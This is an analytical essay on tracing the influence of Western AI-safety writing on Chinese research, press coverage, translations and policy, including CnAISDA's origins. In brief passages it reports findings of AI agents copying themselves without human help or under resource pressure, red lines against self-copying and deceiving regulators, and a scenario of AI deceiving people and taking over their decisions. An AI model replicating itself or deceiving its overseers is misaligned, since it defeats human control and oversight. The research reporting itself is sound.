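The Chinese papers from 2024 have the same mix as the Western papers from 2022, so the first distance is 0. The second distance compares the Western papers from 2024 with the Chinese papers from 2022, whose average mix is 40%, 40% and 20%. The Western papers diverge from that average by 0.136 and the Chinese papers by 0.126, so the distance is 0.13. The distance between Chinese and Western papers from the same year is between 0.03 and 0.04. The Chinese papers appear to follow the Western ones by exactly two years.

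But the same figures could appear even if neither community had read the other's work. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two sets of papers. In the example, both communities responded by moving 20 percentage points away from harmful content and adding 10 points to each of the other topics. The Western papers seem to lead only because they started further along. A real difference in speed could also look like influence, for instance if one community posts preprints while the other waits for journals.

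Shuffling the dates at random would show whether the apparent lead could be due to chance, but it wouldn't rule out a shared event as the cause. Running the test on earlier years as well helps with this. If Chinese papers from 2021 were no closer to Western papers from 2019 than Western papers from 2021 were to Chinese papers from 2019, a two-year lag that appears only after ChatGPT's release is suspicious, because both groups may have been responding to the release.

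Nobody seems to have published this test for AI safety. The nearest equivalent is Min and colleagues' comparison of keywords across AI as a whole. Their result was weakened because their method itself made the delay shrink, a problem that fixing the gap at two years would at least avoid.

### Scoring single documents

Other methods try to identify which documents changed the conversation. In Gerrish and Blei's document influence model, the probability of each word in a topic drifts from year to year, and influential documents pull it towards their own vocabulary:

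next year's topic = this year's topic + Σ (influence score × the document's words) + random drift

Each use of a word has more effect if the word was rare. The program then finds the influence scores that best explain how the vocabulary changed, without using citations.

Gerrish and Blei tested the model on computational linguistics papers and on samples from *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The best correlations between influence scores and citations were 0.37, 0.28 and 0.20. After they shuffled the dates, the correlation never exceeded 0.018, so the order of the documents mattered. But a simpler score, based only on how much more common a document's words were after it appeared than before, did nearly as well on two of the three collections.

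Papers whose influence scores and citation counts differ are more informative. The most-cited paper in the linguistics sample described the Penn Treebank, a large collection of sentences labelled with their grammar. It ranked 2,569th of 7,561 papers for influence because it described a very useful dataset in ordinary language. The paper on the Peking University group's BeaverTails dataset could score badly for the same reason.

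The highest influence score in *Nature* went to a short 1969 column on American higher education for which Gerrish and Blei found no citation data. They call the column prescient, but it may have been prescient without influencing later writers, since someone who notices a trend early will use the words that everyone else uses later, even if nobody reads the column.

Barron, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Individuals, institutions, and innovation in the debates of the French Revolution*, used a more transparent measure on 44,913 speeches from France's first revolutionary parliament. They built a model with 100 topics and gave each speech three scores:

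novelty = average divergence of the speech from the speeches just before it

transience = average divergence of the speech from the speeches just after it

resonance = novelty − transience

A speech has high resonance if it broke with what came before and later speakers kept to its pattern. Robespierre's speeches scored high on both novelty and resonance. Leading conservatives such as the Abbé Maury used familiar patterns, which also persisted.

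Researchers could apply the measure across countries by comparing a Western paper with the Chinese papers published before and after it. For example, an invented Western paper from 2023 devotes 20% of its text to harmful content, 50% to attacks and 30% to loss of control. Measured against the Chinese averages in the table, its novelty is 0.53 bits and its transience is 0.14 bits, so its resonance in China is 0.39 bits. Any other paper with the same mix would get the same score, even if no Chinese researcher had read it.

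Barron and colleagues note that the first speech after a major outside event will score high on novelty, and they checked that their results held after adjusting for the day of each debate. They also point out that the method tracks patterns of speech rather than agreement, so a speaker can have high resonance even if everybody rejects his proposal.

Low resonance is also ambiguous. The parliament's committees introduced many new items that left little trace in later speeches, often because the members accepted them with hardly any discussion. A safety standard that every Chinese company adopted without comment would look equally unimportant.

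### Comparing texts in two languages

All these measures need a shared vocabulary. Researchers can get one for papers in English, but Chinese-language documents require either translation or a multilingual embedding model. Such a model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, and its training pushes sentences with similar meanings towards similar lists, whatever their language. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

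similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. A researcher could take each Chinese abstract, find the most similar Western abstracts, and check whether those came out earlier or later. No published comparison of Chinese and Western safety papers seems to do this.

Embedding models usually learn from much more English than Chinese, so they may miss distinctions that matter in Chinese policy writing. For example, "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the habit of preparing for the worst case, could be placed close to English sentences about profits. Many models also place texts in the same language too close together, which would make Chinese papers look more insular than they are. Before using a model, a researcher should test it on sentences with reliable translations, and on pairs that share a dictionary translation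 but mean different things. If the pairs with different meanings score as highly as the reliable translations, the model's distances are useless for this purpose.

Machine translation has a similar weakness, because it hides the double meaning of *anquan*. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) kept the original words when they compared official Chinese, US and EU policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They looked for terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than chance would predict. The closest neighbours of *anquan* included "stability" (稳定), testing, and rights and interests. The closest neighbours of "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability" in the American texts, while "health" ranked first in the European texts.

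Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. That is plausible, but the American evidence is thin. Their method uses overlapping windows, so one occurrence of a word normally falls in 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15, which suggests that each word occurred once. "Stability" appears in 135, so it probably occurred about nine times. A few more documents could change the ranking. Policy texts also may not reflect how Chinese researchers use *anquan*.

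Using a chatbot to translate or classify the documents also risks introducing the model's political bias. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that American and Chinese models took different positions on disputed subjects. On a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US), the two groups were 0.14 apart on the dollar's dominance, 0.84 on technology and semiconductors, and 1.50 on Taiwan. The study didn't test translation or the classification of safety papers, but it would be sensible to run the same documents through one model from each country and have a person read the cases where they disagree.

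### What readers found in the originals

The most careful recent comparison is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which used 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, company white papers and technical reports on models. Researchers fluent in both languages extracted 430 passages and graded how far the two countries agreed on each risk.

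| Overlap | Risks |
|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity |
| Weak | Privacy |

Reading the originals revealed differences that a topic model could easily miss. Chinese and American documents both covered dangerous chemicals. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, tested for them under "content security", in the same category as gambling and pornography, whereas President Biden's 2023 executive order addressed how much extra help an AI system would give someone making a weapon. The American documents also discussed persuasion by AI, self-replication and escape from human oversight far more than the Chinese ones.

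Siddiqui and colleagues had two people grade each case of overlap separately and then settle their disagreements, but they published no measure of how often the two agreed. The American side of the comparison also relies heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump has since rescinded. Because the study describes a single period, it can't show which side took up a topic first. The study's one direct sign of Chinese awareness of American work is a Tencent white paper that refers to American tests of dangerous capabilities.

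Larger studies of topics don't examine safety separately. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) finds that language-model researchers in both countries focus heavily on reasoning, hallucination and more efficient ways to adapt models, and that those in China particularly emphasize models that combine images and text. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) maps 150 AI topics and treats two as related if the same authors write about both. A safety researcher could use the same method to connect Chinese and English topics without translation, by looking at Chinese authors who publish in both languages.

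### Alignment, superalignment and red lines

Nobody seems to have established who first used 对齐 ("alignment") for the goals of AI systems. In July 2022, Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing AI institute, and his colleagues published a paper in *Science Robotics* on "value alignment" between people and robots, an early use of the English term by a group with Chinese members. The Peking University survey followed in October 2023.

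Within a few years, the term moved from research into government documents. TC260's September 2024 framework had provisions on value alignment, and in January 2025 the committee proposed standards for "safety alignment", as Concordia AI reports. These dates don't show where the Chinese authors found the term. A search for the earliest use should also cover other phrases for the same idea, such as 价值一致 (consistency of values).

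"Superalignment" is easier to trace because few people would invent the term independently. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on controlling systems much more intelligent than people. For dating the term's arrival in China, the first version of the Peking University survey is more reliable than a later revision.

OpenAI disbanded its superalignment team in May 2024, but Chinese researchers kept working on the problem. In January 2025, a group at Alibaba showed that a debate between two strong models could help a weaker model supervise a stronger one. That March, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social-media company Xiaohongshu proposed that people judge critiques of an AI system's critiques instead of its answers. They found that this was often easier for people, though current models were bad at critiquing their own critiques. Concordia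 AI describes both papers as work on superalignment, so anyone plotting the term's adoption would need to check whether it appears in the papers themselves.

"Red line" is the hardest of the three terms to trace. Chinese officials had used 红线 for years, most famously for the minimum area of farmland the country must preserve. European campaigners were calling for red lines in AI law by January 2021. The term took on a more specific meaning in March 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Their joint statement listed things no AI system should do, including copying itself without permission and deceiving regulators.

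That December, Pan Xudong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published "Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line". They reported that AI agents built on two openly available models, one American and one Chinese, could make working copies of themselves without human help. A second paper, in March 2025, extended the finding to more models and, like the first, was mainly about what AI systems are able to do.

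Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested whether agents would copy themselves unprompted, for example when a system was overloaded or someone reduced the agent's resources. More than half of the 21 models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

METR, then called ARC Evals, was already testing whether models could replicate themselves in 2023, so the idea of the test appeared in the West before it appeared in China. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own replication tests, RepliBench, in April 2025, after the Fudan papers, but the timing alone doesn't show that the Fudan results influenced the British work.

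Western use of the term also grew. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent figures signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, timed for the UN General Assembly. Western scientists had helped write the Beijing statement, and Europeans had used the term before them, so this was not simply a Chinese phrase spreading west. Siddiqui and colleagues note that CAICT renamed its "content security" category "bottom lines/red lines", which could reflect either the dialogue or ordinary Chinese policy language.

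Searching for the particular combination of dangers in the Beijing statement is better than searching for the phrase "red lines". The AI-45° Law paper, for instance, would match. The Global Call is harder to match because it leaves governments to decide what the red lines should be.

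## Tracing translations and press coverage

A translation or summary can show that someone in China read a Western text, whereas word statistics can only show that Chinese and Western writing grew more alike. To trace a text, a researcher lists every Chinese version they can find, from full translations to forum threads, and records who published each one, when, what they copied it from and how many people opened it. The researcher then compares each version with the original line by line, marking what the Chinese writer kept, softened, cut, added or got wrong.

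*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, a LessWrong post from 2025, does much of this tracing for nine Chinese items. "AI 2027" is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years, during a race between the United States and China. AI Era (新智元), a WeChat account with millions of followers, published the first Chinese article on 4 April 2025, less than a day after the original came out. The article then appeared on Sina Finance and on The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state media outlet.

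Shared mistakes are especially useful for working out who copied whom. AI Era's headline described "AI 2027" as 76 pages long, but the document has 71. Two days later a small blog gave the same wrong number. The blogger probably got it from AI Era, or from someone who had copied AI Era, unless an early version of the file had 76 pages. Correct details are less informative, because two people who read the original separately will both get them right.

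The post reports finding only one full translation of "AI 2027", credited to Google's Gemini 2.5 model, and it had 105 views. A thread about the scenario on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had 155,480. Most of the Chinese writers seem to have worked directly from the English, so a search limited to published translations would have suggested that China had ignored the scenario.

### The study of four essays

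Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, conducted the largest study of this kind during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Duff collected 61 mainland Chinese sources that discuss four Western essays predicting superintelligent AI within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Likely total readership | Sources that mention US–China competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
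| "AI 2027" (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A US–China race could end in loss of control | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" (Amodei) | Powerful AI brings several kinds of danger, which people can defend against | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| "Situational Awareness" (Leopold Aschenbrenner) | The US should keep its lead with an AI Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
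| "Superintelligence Strategy" (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang) | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not reported |
| All four | | 61 | | 43% |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu threads had the most, with nearly 200,000 views for "AI 2027" and nearly 280,000 for Amodei's essay. Duff thought the best summaries came from AI Era and a similar account, Synced (机器之心). Interest in an essay sometimes had little to do with safety. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund had done well.

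State-affiliated organisations paid little attention to Western AI-safety writing. The Paper carried items on "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy". Even these examples may overstate their interest, since the "AI 2027" article that the LessWrong post traced to The Paper was a repost from AI Era.

Duff classified 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. He calls the overall pattern serious and sympathetic, but a journalist who summarises an essay without comment hasn't agreed with it. In the Zhihu thread on "AI 2027", some contributors called the scenario semi-science fiction or suspected that its real purpose was to sway American policy, and many resented the role it gave China. Another contributor took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had turned out well. Giving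 a thread like that a single label would hide the disagreement within it.

The 43% share, about 26 sources, also varies by essay. About 12 of those sources must concern "AI 2027" and four Amodei's essay, which leaves about ten of the 19 sources on the other two essays, assuming that each source covers only one. So roughly half the coverage of two essays about competition between states didn't mention competition between the US and China. That is better evidence of avoidance than the 18% for Amodei's essay, which covers many other dangers and is easier to summarise without mentioning that competition.

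The LessWrong post provides a rough check on the 60%. Five of its nine items clearly mention the race. A sixth, a column on Tencent News, is hard to classify. Its timeline includes China "fully awakening" to AI in mid-2026, which the columnist jokes has already happened, but he leaves out the rivalry itself. The share is therefore 56% or 67%, depending on whether the coder counts the column. The two samples probably overlap, so the post doesn't independently confirm the 60%.

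### Softened and missing passages

| Chinese version | What the original contains | What the Chinese writer did |
|---|---|---|
| Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), near-complete translation of Amodei | A paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat | Cut it, but kept the general discussion of authoritarian misuse |
| Headhunting firm's translation of Amodei | "CCP" | Wrote "large state entities" |
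| 硅星GenAI, summary of Amodei | The authoritarian threat from the Chinese government | Wrote of "misuse for seizing power" in general |
| AI Era on "AI 2027" | A timeline with events in both countries | Cut every event involving China |
| Liu Wei's blog on "AI 2027" | Chinese spies steal an American model; a Chinese AI betrays its makers | Kept both, but called China 东大 ("East Big") |
| Post on Juejin, a site for programmers | The race, the theft and Taiwan | Kept all three, under the title "A Science Fiction Article" |

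Duff and the LessWrong post both give self-censorship as the most likely explanation. People in mainland China can open all four essays, and some Chinese writers discussed the sensitive parts openly, which they probably would not have done if the authorities had banned the subject. Liu Wei's nickname for China suggests he expected trouble from a filter, although the post suggests he may live abroad.

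But Duff could collect only what was still online. The Carnegie Endowment describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about Xi Jinping's remarks on immortality. The message appeared in the user's desktop app but vanished from their phone and never reached the colleague. Nobody has shown that WeChat treats essays about AI this way. If it does, the bluntest articles would be missing from Duff's sample, and the caution of the remaining articles would look like the editors' own choice.

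Commercial motives could produce the same cuts. Duff suggests that readers of technology news care more about the technology than about geopolitics, which would also help explain why "Superintelligence Strategy" did so poorly. An editor who had seen the angry comments on Zhihu might remove the Chinese villains to avoid annoying customers. Some of the apparent pattern comes from copying, because AIEra's edited timeline reached three platforms but was edited only once.

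One of the nine items is a subtitled excerpt from a long interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander. The uploader posted only the first 46 minutes, which leaves out the section on the race with China. The post attributes this to an editorial preference, but the missing part also includes sections on misalignment and on whether superintelligence could transform science, so the uploader may simply have stopped there.

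A comparison with Western coverage would help. If only a quarter of American articles about Amodei's essay mention competition with China, then 18% is weak evidence of censorship. A LessWrong commenter proposed such a comparison for "AI 2027" and had a chatbot do a quick survey, but nobody seems to have done it properly.

Any differences between a text and an ordinary translation that both sides approve would also give a baseline for judging press coverage. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* is suitable because it provides a statement by scientists including Bengio, Russell and Yao in both languages. The Chinese version uses 对齐 for "align" and includes the demand that leading developers spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

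The cuts mostly left the technical warnings intact, so Chinese readers learned that advanced AI might escape human control. But in "AI 2027", developers press on after seeing signs of misalignment partly because of the race with China, and a version without China loses much of that explanation. Some writers also dropped one of the scenario's two endings. Liu Wei described only the ending in which the race continues, while a video presenter on Bilibili described only the one in which developers slow down. People who relied on one or the other would have come away with very different ideas of what "AI 2027" predicts.

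### From readership to influence

Beyond his counts, Duff argues that the people who write for AI Era and Synced may significantly influence policymakers and important employees of Chinese AI companies, citing Sheehan's work on how ideas reach regulators. He also thinks the coverage makes it less likely that Chinese developers will build advanced systems without knowing about loss of control.

The counts are evidence of awareness but not of use, because a view only means that someone opened a page. One reader may have opened five articles on "AI 2027" without finishing any. AI Era and Synced each have millions of followers, so an article with 100,000 views reached only a small part of the usual audience. The keenest readers may also have learned little from the articles, since Huang Tiejun had already been writing in Chinese about machines surpassing people for a decade. Editors may have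 covered the essays because their readers were already worried about AI, in which case the coverage was more a result of that concern than a cause.

Investigators could test awareness by asking a few hundred researchers who have published Chinese AI papers which of the essays they have read, and in which language. The list should include a made-up title to identify people who claim to have read essays they haven't. Investigators could test for use by searching Chinese papers for ideas with unusual names, such as "mutual assured AI malfunction", the term for deterrence in "Superintelligence Strategy". They could also look for repeated mistakes. A paper that mistakenly said "AI 2027" was 76 pages long would show that its author had relied on the Chinese press.

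No published work shows that any of this has happened yet. In the traced coverage, the closest link to researchers is a Weibo account affiliated with Peking University, which retold "AI 2027" within a day and presented it as a serious projection. The retelling is evidence of awareness, but not of influence on research.

### Chinese editions of the main books

Books reach fewer people than WeChat articles, but their readers spend more time on the argument. All the main Western books on AI safety have Chinese editions.

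| Book | English edition | Chinese edition | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (Bostrom) | 2014 | 超级智能, CITIC Press, 2015 | Zhang Tiwei and Zhang Yuqing |
| *Life 3.0* (Tegmark) | 2017 | 生命3.0, Zhejiang Education Publishing House, 2018 | Wang Jieshu |
| *Human Compatible* (Russell) | 2019 | AI新生, CITIC Press, 2020 | Zhang Yi |
| *The Alignment Problem* (Brian Christian) | 2020 | 人机对齐, Hunan Science and Technology Press, 2023 | Tang Lu |

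Publishers softened at least one of the titles. Russell's English subtitle is "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control", while the Chinese one is about cracking the code of coexistence between people and machines.

A Chinese edition mainly shows that a publisher expected the book to sell. According to a commenter in *Shouldn't there be a Chinese translation of Human Compatible?*, a LessWrong discussion that predates the book's Chinese edition, a local publisher usually decides that a book is worth translating, buys the rights and hires a translator. Publication dates therefore partly follow demand. When CITIC published Murray Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* in 2016, China Daily's *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time* (2016) reported that people in the Chinese technology industry were already keenly discussing such ideas. *The Alignment Problem*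 took almost three years to appear in Chinese, and came out only after ChatGPT had made the subject easier to sell.

Forewords and endorsements are more informative, because they identify Chinese researchers who were willing to put their names to the book. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a Concordia AI analyst answered a question from jskatt, in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, by quoting a talk from February 2022. According to the analyst, Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, had endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, and Zhang had discussed the book with Russell at a leading Chinese AI conference. Publishers ask well-known people for endorsements, so these don't prove that the book changed either man's research. The analyst added that many Chinese safety researchers still worked on robustness and interpretability rather than Russell's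 main subject, how to specify a system's goals.

Enthusiasts translated shorter works into Chinese. Concordia's translations, for example, advertised a lecture series whose speakers included Tegmark, Christian and Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind reinforcement learning from human feedback. Volunteers translated the *Alignment Newsletter*, a research digest. Because these translators wanted to spread the ideas, the number of translations is a poor guide to how many Chinese readers wanted to read them.

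Checking which edition researchers cite can help show whether they used the Chinese one. Their wording is also evidence, because each translator had to choose Chinese phrases for terms such as "treacherous turn", and an author who repeats an unusual choice probably read that translation.

As with *Human Compatible*, the most influential Chinese researchers may not have needed any of these editions. Perhaps they already read English, as those who publish at international conferences must. A missing translation would have mattered more to students, officials and journalists.

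### Reading Chinese work in English

Few Western safety researchers read Chinese, so most rely on a handful of intermediaries. Jeffrey Ding translates articles and reports for his newsletter, ChinAI. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown translates official documents and some research, mostly for readers interested in national security. Much of the rest of what safety researchers read about Chinese work comes from Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, and its yearly reports.

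These intermediaries decide what English readers can see, and chance plays a part. ChinAI's subscribers vote on what Ding should translate. *The Bostrom of China?*, Ding's 2018 issue, presented a long essay on superintelligence by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding had never heard of Zhao until a friend passed the essay on, although a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China.

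Zhao treats superintelligence as an existential risk, and wants a mechanism that destroys any system that tries to change its own programming. He also argues that people need abundant energy so that they don't have to compete with machines for it, and a new political order based on *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), his own theory of world government. These last two proposals don't come from Bostrom, although the headline suggests that Zhao is a local version of him. Routledge's English collection of Zhao's essays on AI, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao, 2027), opens with a section called "Before ChatGPT", which suggests that English readers can wait years for a translation.

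The language barrier makes Chinese work look less original than it is, even if every translation is perfect. Suppose Chinese researchers write 100 texts on AI safety, 40 in English and 60 in Chinese, and 32 of the English texts and 18 of the Chinese ones are derived from Western work. Half of the texts are then derivative. If translators choose six of the Chinese texts at random, someone who reads only English can read 46 texts, and about 34 of them, or nearly three-quarters, are derivative. Even if all six translated texts are original, the share is about 70%, because the other 40 texts were written in English and 32 of those are derivative.

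These figures are invented, but the problem affects real judgements. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* dismissed the Chinese forums as derivative, but most posts on them were in English. It also warned that Chinese scientists know which phrases help get a paper into Western journals. If so, their papers in English will exaggerate how much they share Western concerns. Readers abroad would also have missed many of the speeches Logogram quotes, because nobody had promoted them in English.

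Untranslated work can also use a Western term but reach a different conclusion. Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call value alignment the dominant approach to AI ethics but argue that it leads to a dead end. They fear "reverse value alignment", in which AI deceives people about its values, takes over their decisions and finally reshapes what they value. They would replace human control with a balance between people and AI as two subjects. Anyone who read only their keywords would count the paper as another Chinese adoption of "alignment". Western writers have described similar dangers, though, so it isn't clear how much of the argument is new.

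Some work published in Chinese also has ties to Western institutions. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a book on AI by 17 thinkers that CITIC published in 2020, draws on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas. According to the Berggruen Institute, which has its headquarters in Los Angeles, the contributors included several of its fellows, among them Zhao.

A translator's choice of a single word can change what readers notice in a document. In 2025 CAICT, the government think tank, published a report on the governance of AI *anquan*, a word that can mean "security" or "safety". If the translator chooses "security", English readers will expect material on cyberattacks and find plenty of it. The report cites a German paper on jailbreaks and a list of common vulnerabilities in language models, and its authors' affiliations include the Ministry of Public Security. If the translator chooses "safety", the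 same readers are more likely to notice a passage on unknown risks from fast-improving models, including failures of value alignment (价值对齐失效).

ChinAI translates *anquan* as both "safety" and "security", and translates the Chinese phrase as "value alignment lapses". "Failure of value alignment" would be at least as accurate, since 失效 means that something has stopped working. A lapse sounds like a brief slip, whereas "alignment failure" is a stock phrase in Western writing about loss of control. Depending on the noun, English readers could think CAICT has adopted the Western argument or noted a minor fault. The sources don't show which reading is right, because the section cites Stanford's AI Index, which is a yearly collection of statistics and not an argument about alignment.

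Mistakes can also last longer when few people can check them. In the summer of 2025, Ding concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark had shrunk to little more than hallucination tests, and he repeated this when he translated the governance report. The following year, ChinAI published a correction saying he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT had rated two of those models high-risk.

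## Following people, meetings and policy documents

Press coverage can show that an idea reached Chinese readers, but not that any of them acted on it. Researchers use process tracing to find out how an idea came to influence a decision. They pick a decision, such as a new regulation or institute, and work backwards through the drafts, speeches and meetings that led to it. At each step they ask who introduced the idea and where that person had come across it.

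It is easy to assemble a plausible story this way, because so many people attend conferences and some of them later advise governments. The researcher should therefore write down beforehand what would count against the story. Four findings would weaken the claim that Western safety writing shaped Chinese policy:

- Chinese policy documents used the key phrases before Western texts did.
- The drafters took their wording from older Chinese documents.
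- The drafters had no contact with anyone who knew the Western arguments.
- Officials gave the warnings only abroad, or only in English.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named several kinds of evidence by how much they can prove. A story must pass a "hoop test" to survive. For example, the foreign text has to be older than the Chinese one that supposedly borrowed from it. Passing proves little, since plenty of unrelated texts are older too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising if the story were false, such as a long phrase that matches almost word for word. Bayes' rule expresses the difference:

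odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the story is true ÷ chance of it if the story is false)

China's attendance at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England was striking, but it is weak evidence that China's leaders worried about catastrophic risk. Sheehan points out that China had other reasons to go, including a fear of exclusion from international rule-making. An analyst might start with a 50% probability that the leaders were worried, and estimate a 90% chance that they would send someone if they were and an 80% chance if they were not. Their attendance would then raise the probability that they were worried to only 53%.

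### How foreign debates enter Chinese regulation

In his longer papers on how China makes AI rules, Sheehan describes a four-layer funnel. Problems in the real world create pressure to act, and Communist Party ideology limits the acceptable responses. In what he calls the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think-tank researchers and company policy staff then debate solutions, some of them foreign. Finally, the bureaucracy turns a few proposals into rules. For example, a Chinese magazine's 2020 investigation of how delivery apps treated couriers helped get worker protections into the regulation on recommendation algorithms. Tencent promoted "deep synthesis" as a more neutral name for deepfake technology, and the regulator adopted the term.

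Academics seem to matter most for AI safety. Sheehan notes that they fill the government's advisory bodies, while Chinese business leaders are less willing or able than American ones to shape public debate. By 2024 Gao Wen, a co-author of the 2021 paper that drew on Bostrom, was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top leadership. A paper with few readers can be influential if one of its authors has such access.

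*AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American research group FAR.AI, explains that China often tries policies locally before adopting them nationally. It counts six provincial jurisdictions with policies on AGI or large models, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong. Those policies mainly promote development but also cover safety testing. A researcher who reads only national documents could credit a foreign summit with a policy that Beijing's city government had already tried.

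### From a few scientists to a national institute

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the most detailed tracing so far. It explains the origins of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents. The table combines this account with Sheehan's.

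| Date | Event | Evidence for a Western contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s to 2021 | A few Chinese scientists discuss catastrophic risk | Documented in the 2021 paper, which cites Bostrom |
| September 2021 | A science ministry committee under Xue Lan calls for AI to remain under human control | Inferred |
| May 2023 | Chinese scientists sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Documented by their signatures |
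| October 2023 | Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeats the call for human control | Inferred; the wording echoes the 2021 document |
| November 2023 | China attends the Bletchley summit and signs its declaration | Documented, but the motive is unclear |
| March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists agree on red lines in Beijing | Documented in a joint statement |
| July 2024 | The party's leadership calls for oversight of AI safety | Inferred |
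| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | Documented by its own supporters |

Singer and colleagues date the concern to "at least the late 2010s" and Sheehan to around 2020. Huang Tiejun's article on the "superbrain" shows that the concern predates both.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, issued the 2023 statement, which called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues argue that AI safety became a legitimate policy subject in China because senior Chinese figures signed such statements and attended the Bletchley summit. That seems likely, but Bletchley can't have introduced the idea of human control, because the science ministry's committee had used it two years earlier and Xi repeated it a few weeks before the summit. It's also unclear whether the committee took the idea from abroad.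 Party leaders had long called for "controllable" AI, and Sheehan says they seem to have meant national control by that.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are the most direct contact in the chain. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese-language notice from Tsinghua's institute AIR, names four founders: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu. Meetings took place in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, in Shanghai in 2025 and in London in April 2026. Participants in London warned that groups with limited skills might acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year.

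The evidence of influence is weakest for the July 2024 decision. The Third Plenum, a meeting at which the party's leaders set economic and social policy for the following years, issued it four months after the Beijing dialogue. The placement of the clause on AI among threats to public safety suggests that the leaders had serious harm in mind, but no public record shows who proposed the clause or what they had read. The official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations". An article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology", but its author was an official in Jiangsu Province and may have had no part in drafting the decision. Documenting the link would require a draft, a submission from one of the scientists, or an interview with a person who worked on the text.

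The evidence of Western influence is much stronger for CnAISDA. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley. In June 2024, at a BAAI conference, Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to Max Tegmark's comments about a possible Chinese counterpart. Over the next few months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed to become that counterpart, and several set up institutions or websites. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced one network in June and showed a slide about another at the United Nations in September. When CnAISDA launched, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, described it as equivalent to the foreign institutes.

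The founders acknowledged following a foreign example, but they did not copy what it does. Britain's institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests AI models itself. CnAISDA had no apparent staff or budget of its own in June 2025 and mainly represented China abroad. It is a network of existing institutions, and Singer and colleagues note that Canada, France and India had organised their institutes similarly. CnAISDA is good evidence that a Western institution influenced a Chinese one. Any influence from Western safety writing would be less direct, through its part in persuading the British and Americans to found their institutes.

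Singer and colleagues interpret this history in two ways. They say that ideas from abroad spread into China's political system, which would be influence, but they also describe "parallel evolution guided by common technical understanding", which might not be. Their evidence for foreign influence is strongest for the institute itself and much weaker for the concern that led its founders to want an institute.

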